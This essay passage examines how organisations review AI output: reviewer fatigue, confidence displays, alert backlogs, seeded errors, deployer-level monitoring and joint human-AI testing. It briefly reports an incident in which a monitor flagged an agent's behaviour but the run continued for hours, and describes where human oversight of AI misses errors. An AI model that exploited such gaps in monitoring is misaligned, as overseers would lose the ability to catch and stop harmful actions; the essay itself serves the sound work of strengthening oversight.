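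Once the paralegal knew that the tool's errors were concentrated in contracts with handwritten amendments, she saved most of her checking time by focusing on those contracts. But if everyone in an organisation checks only where a tool is known to fail, nobody will discover where else it fails.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the main American food-assistance programme, with an AI system flagging cases that probably contain a mistake. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors, depending on how many of the detectable errors the AI flagged. When they also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 to 27 did. Some kinds of error never trigger a flag, and the same problem arises when an AI checks another AI's output instead of benefit payments.

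Some tools can also give a confidence estimate with each answer. Campagner and colleagues argue that designers should show people this kind of information about each case, or plausible alternative answers, instead of only a single answer. They didn't test the idea, and it works only if the tool's confidence tends to be low when its answer is wrong. Suppose a tool marks 100 of its 1,000 answers as uncertain, and these contain 15 of its 20 errors. Checking those 100 is a good use of time, but the other five errors are among the 900 answers that reviewers now have a reason to trust. Auditing some of those 900 would show whether five was a fair estimate. Gor and colleagues suggest showing people a running record of the AI's right and wrong answers by subject, which doesn't depend on the tool's own confidence estimates.

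Limiting how much each person reviews is another way to raise the catch rate. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more projected threats after ten minutes. The decline was about 2 percent at first, then accelerated. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes in that time. An organisation that seeds errors into the material under review could set its own limit by measuring how long reviewers work before their catch rate falls.

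An organization that limits how much people review also has to decide what happens to the rest. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review about 50 records of AI agents' work a week. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts, reviewing them at that rate would take almost two years, though the company could presumably work faster in an emergency. If unreviewed actions go ahead by default, the limit protects only the reviewers. Making the agent wait is slower, but safer for actions that nobody can undo.

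Stopping an agent can also take longer than noticing the problem. In one incident at OpenAI, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

### What only the deployer can see

One person rarely sees enough of a tool's errors to notice that it has got worse. Suppose 40 doctors each review 25 AI reports a week, and the share of wrong reports doubles from 4 to 8 percent. If the doctors catch 60 percent of the errors, each goes from correcting about one report every two weeks to slightly more than one a week. None of them would find that unusual. But the hospital would see total corrections rise from about 24 a week to 48, when chance alone would rarely take them above 34 at the old error rate.

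The number of corrections depends on the reviewers as well as the tool, so a hospital that monitors only corrections could easily conclude that the tool is reliable when tired reviewers are missing its errors. If the doctors' catch rate fell to 30 percent in the same week that the tool's error rate doubled, the number of corrections would stay at 24 and the hospital would notice neither change. Seeded errors would reveal the problem, because the doctors would catch half as many of them.

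Disagreement between people and the tool is another useful signal. Few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed the AI's decline, but half of them recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, and anyone pooling those answers would have seen disagreements with the AI increase. A hospital could watch for this pattern by having doctors answer first on a sample of cases, even if answering first doesn't improve their decisions.

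Guidance for hospitals has begun to include monitoring of this kind. The *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* tells managers to track near-misses, overrides and signs that staff are tiring of alerts. A guide from the American Medical Association advises buyers to ask whether there is a defined plan for monitoring a tool after they start using it. Neither document shows that hospitals do this monitoring or that it works.

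### Testing people and AI together

Monitoring finds problems after they have reached patients. Morey and colleagues designed their study to find problems earlier, by testing how nurses perform when the AI does well, badly and somewhere in between.

The nurses and nursing students each rated ten past intensive care cases. They worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data in the patient's record, or with both. The predictions improved their ratings by more than half at best and made them about twice as bad at worst. The notes alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the prediction made little difference.

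The AI struggled with some cases that nurses working alone found easy. The nurses could have corrected it in those cases, but its misleading predictions led them to misjudge patients they would otherwise have assessed correctly. Testing the nurses and the AI separately would have led the hospital to overestimate how well they would perform together.

These results don't show whether the AI would help overall, because that depends on how often its predictions are misleading. Suppose every prediction were either as good or as bad as the extremes in the study, and the gain and the loss were measured from the same baseline. The AI would then improve average ratings as long as fewer than roughly a third of its predictions were misleading. If one in ten were misleading, people using the AI would still do comfortably better on average than people working alone. But a hospital might reject it if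 the misleading predictions were mostly about patients close to collapse, which is why Morey and colleagues want to keep the results for good and bad predictions separate.

They acknowledge that such tests are slower and more expensive than testing an AI by itself, and need expertise that many organisations lack. They are developing software to make the tests easier to run, so they have a stake in the method's success. No test before deployment can cover every situation. Still, a hospital could run a small version with a few dozen old cases, as long as the AI was badly wrong in some of them.

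### What planted errors cost

Seeded errors take time that reviewers could spend on real work. At five minutes each, reviewing 50 of them takes just over four hours, and someone has to write them. That is little compared with the time needed to review 1,000 outputs, but review itself can take too long. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Patrick Hall, of George Washington University's business school, on an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying. In a case like that, doing the job by hand may be faster, and measuring the catch rate won't shorten the review.

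Planted errors could also make people distrust the tool. In the worked example, the tool's real error rate is 2 percent, but reviewers handle 70 errors in 1,050 summaries, or nearly 7 percent. They may conclude that the tool errs three times as often as it does and start rejecting good output. Telling them afterwards which errors were planted should help, and tracking how often they reject good output would show whether it had.

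Reviewers may also resent being tested. American Banker reports that the consultant Leigh Coney suggests sharing the results with the whole team anonymously. This fits the airport evidence, since a few dozen seeded errors provide little information about any one person. But reviewers who know about the tests may be more careful when they suspect one, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that the results will then overstate how well they do in ordinary work.

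Buser and colleagues note that feedback can mislead a screener, who may wrongly assume that a bag is safe after reporting a threat and learning that it wasn't a projected one. They therefore recommend keeping covert tests. In other workplaces, the more obvious danger is that a missed seeded error reaches a patient or a judge, so the software has to remove every seeded error before anyone uses the output.

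### Errors that no reviewer can recognise

None of these measures helps a reviewer who can't recognise an error even when looking straight at it. The catch-rate calculation wouldn't reveal such errors either. The 12 real errors in the example are all of a kind that people can recognise, so the estimate of 20 leaves out any they can't.

Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read all the text the agents produced. But a computer verified the resulting proof, so people can rely on the result without following how the agents found it, as long as the theorem was stated correctly.

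Few jobs have a checker like that. No program can establish that a hiring recommendation was fair or that a treatment plan was the best available. An organisation can sometimes compare the tool's advice with what happened later, as a hospital could by following patients for a year. Until it has those results, it can restrict the tool to decisions where a hidden error would do little harm. The hospital might let the tool suggest extra tests, for instance, but not cancel any that a doctor has ordered.
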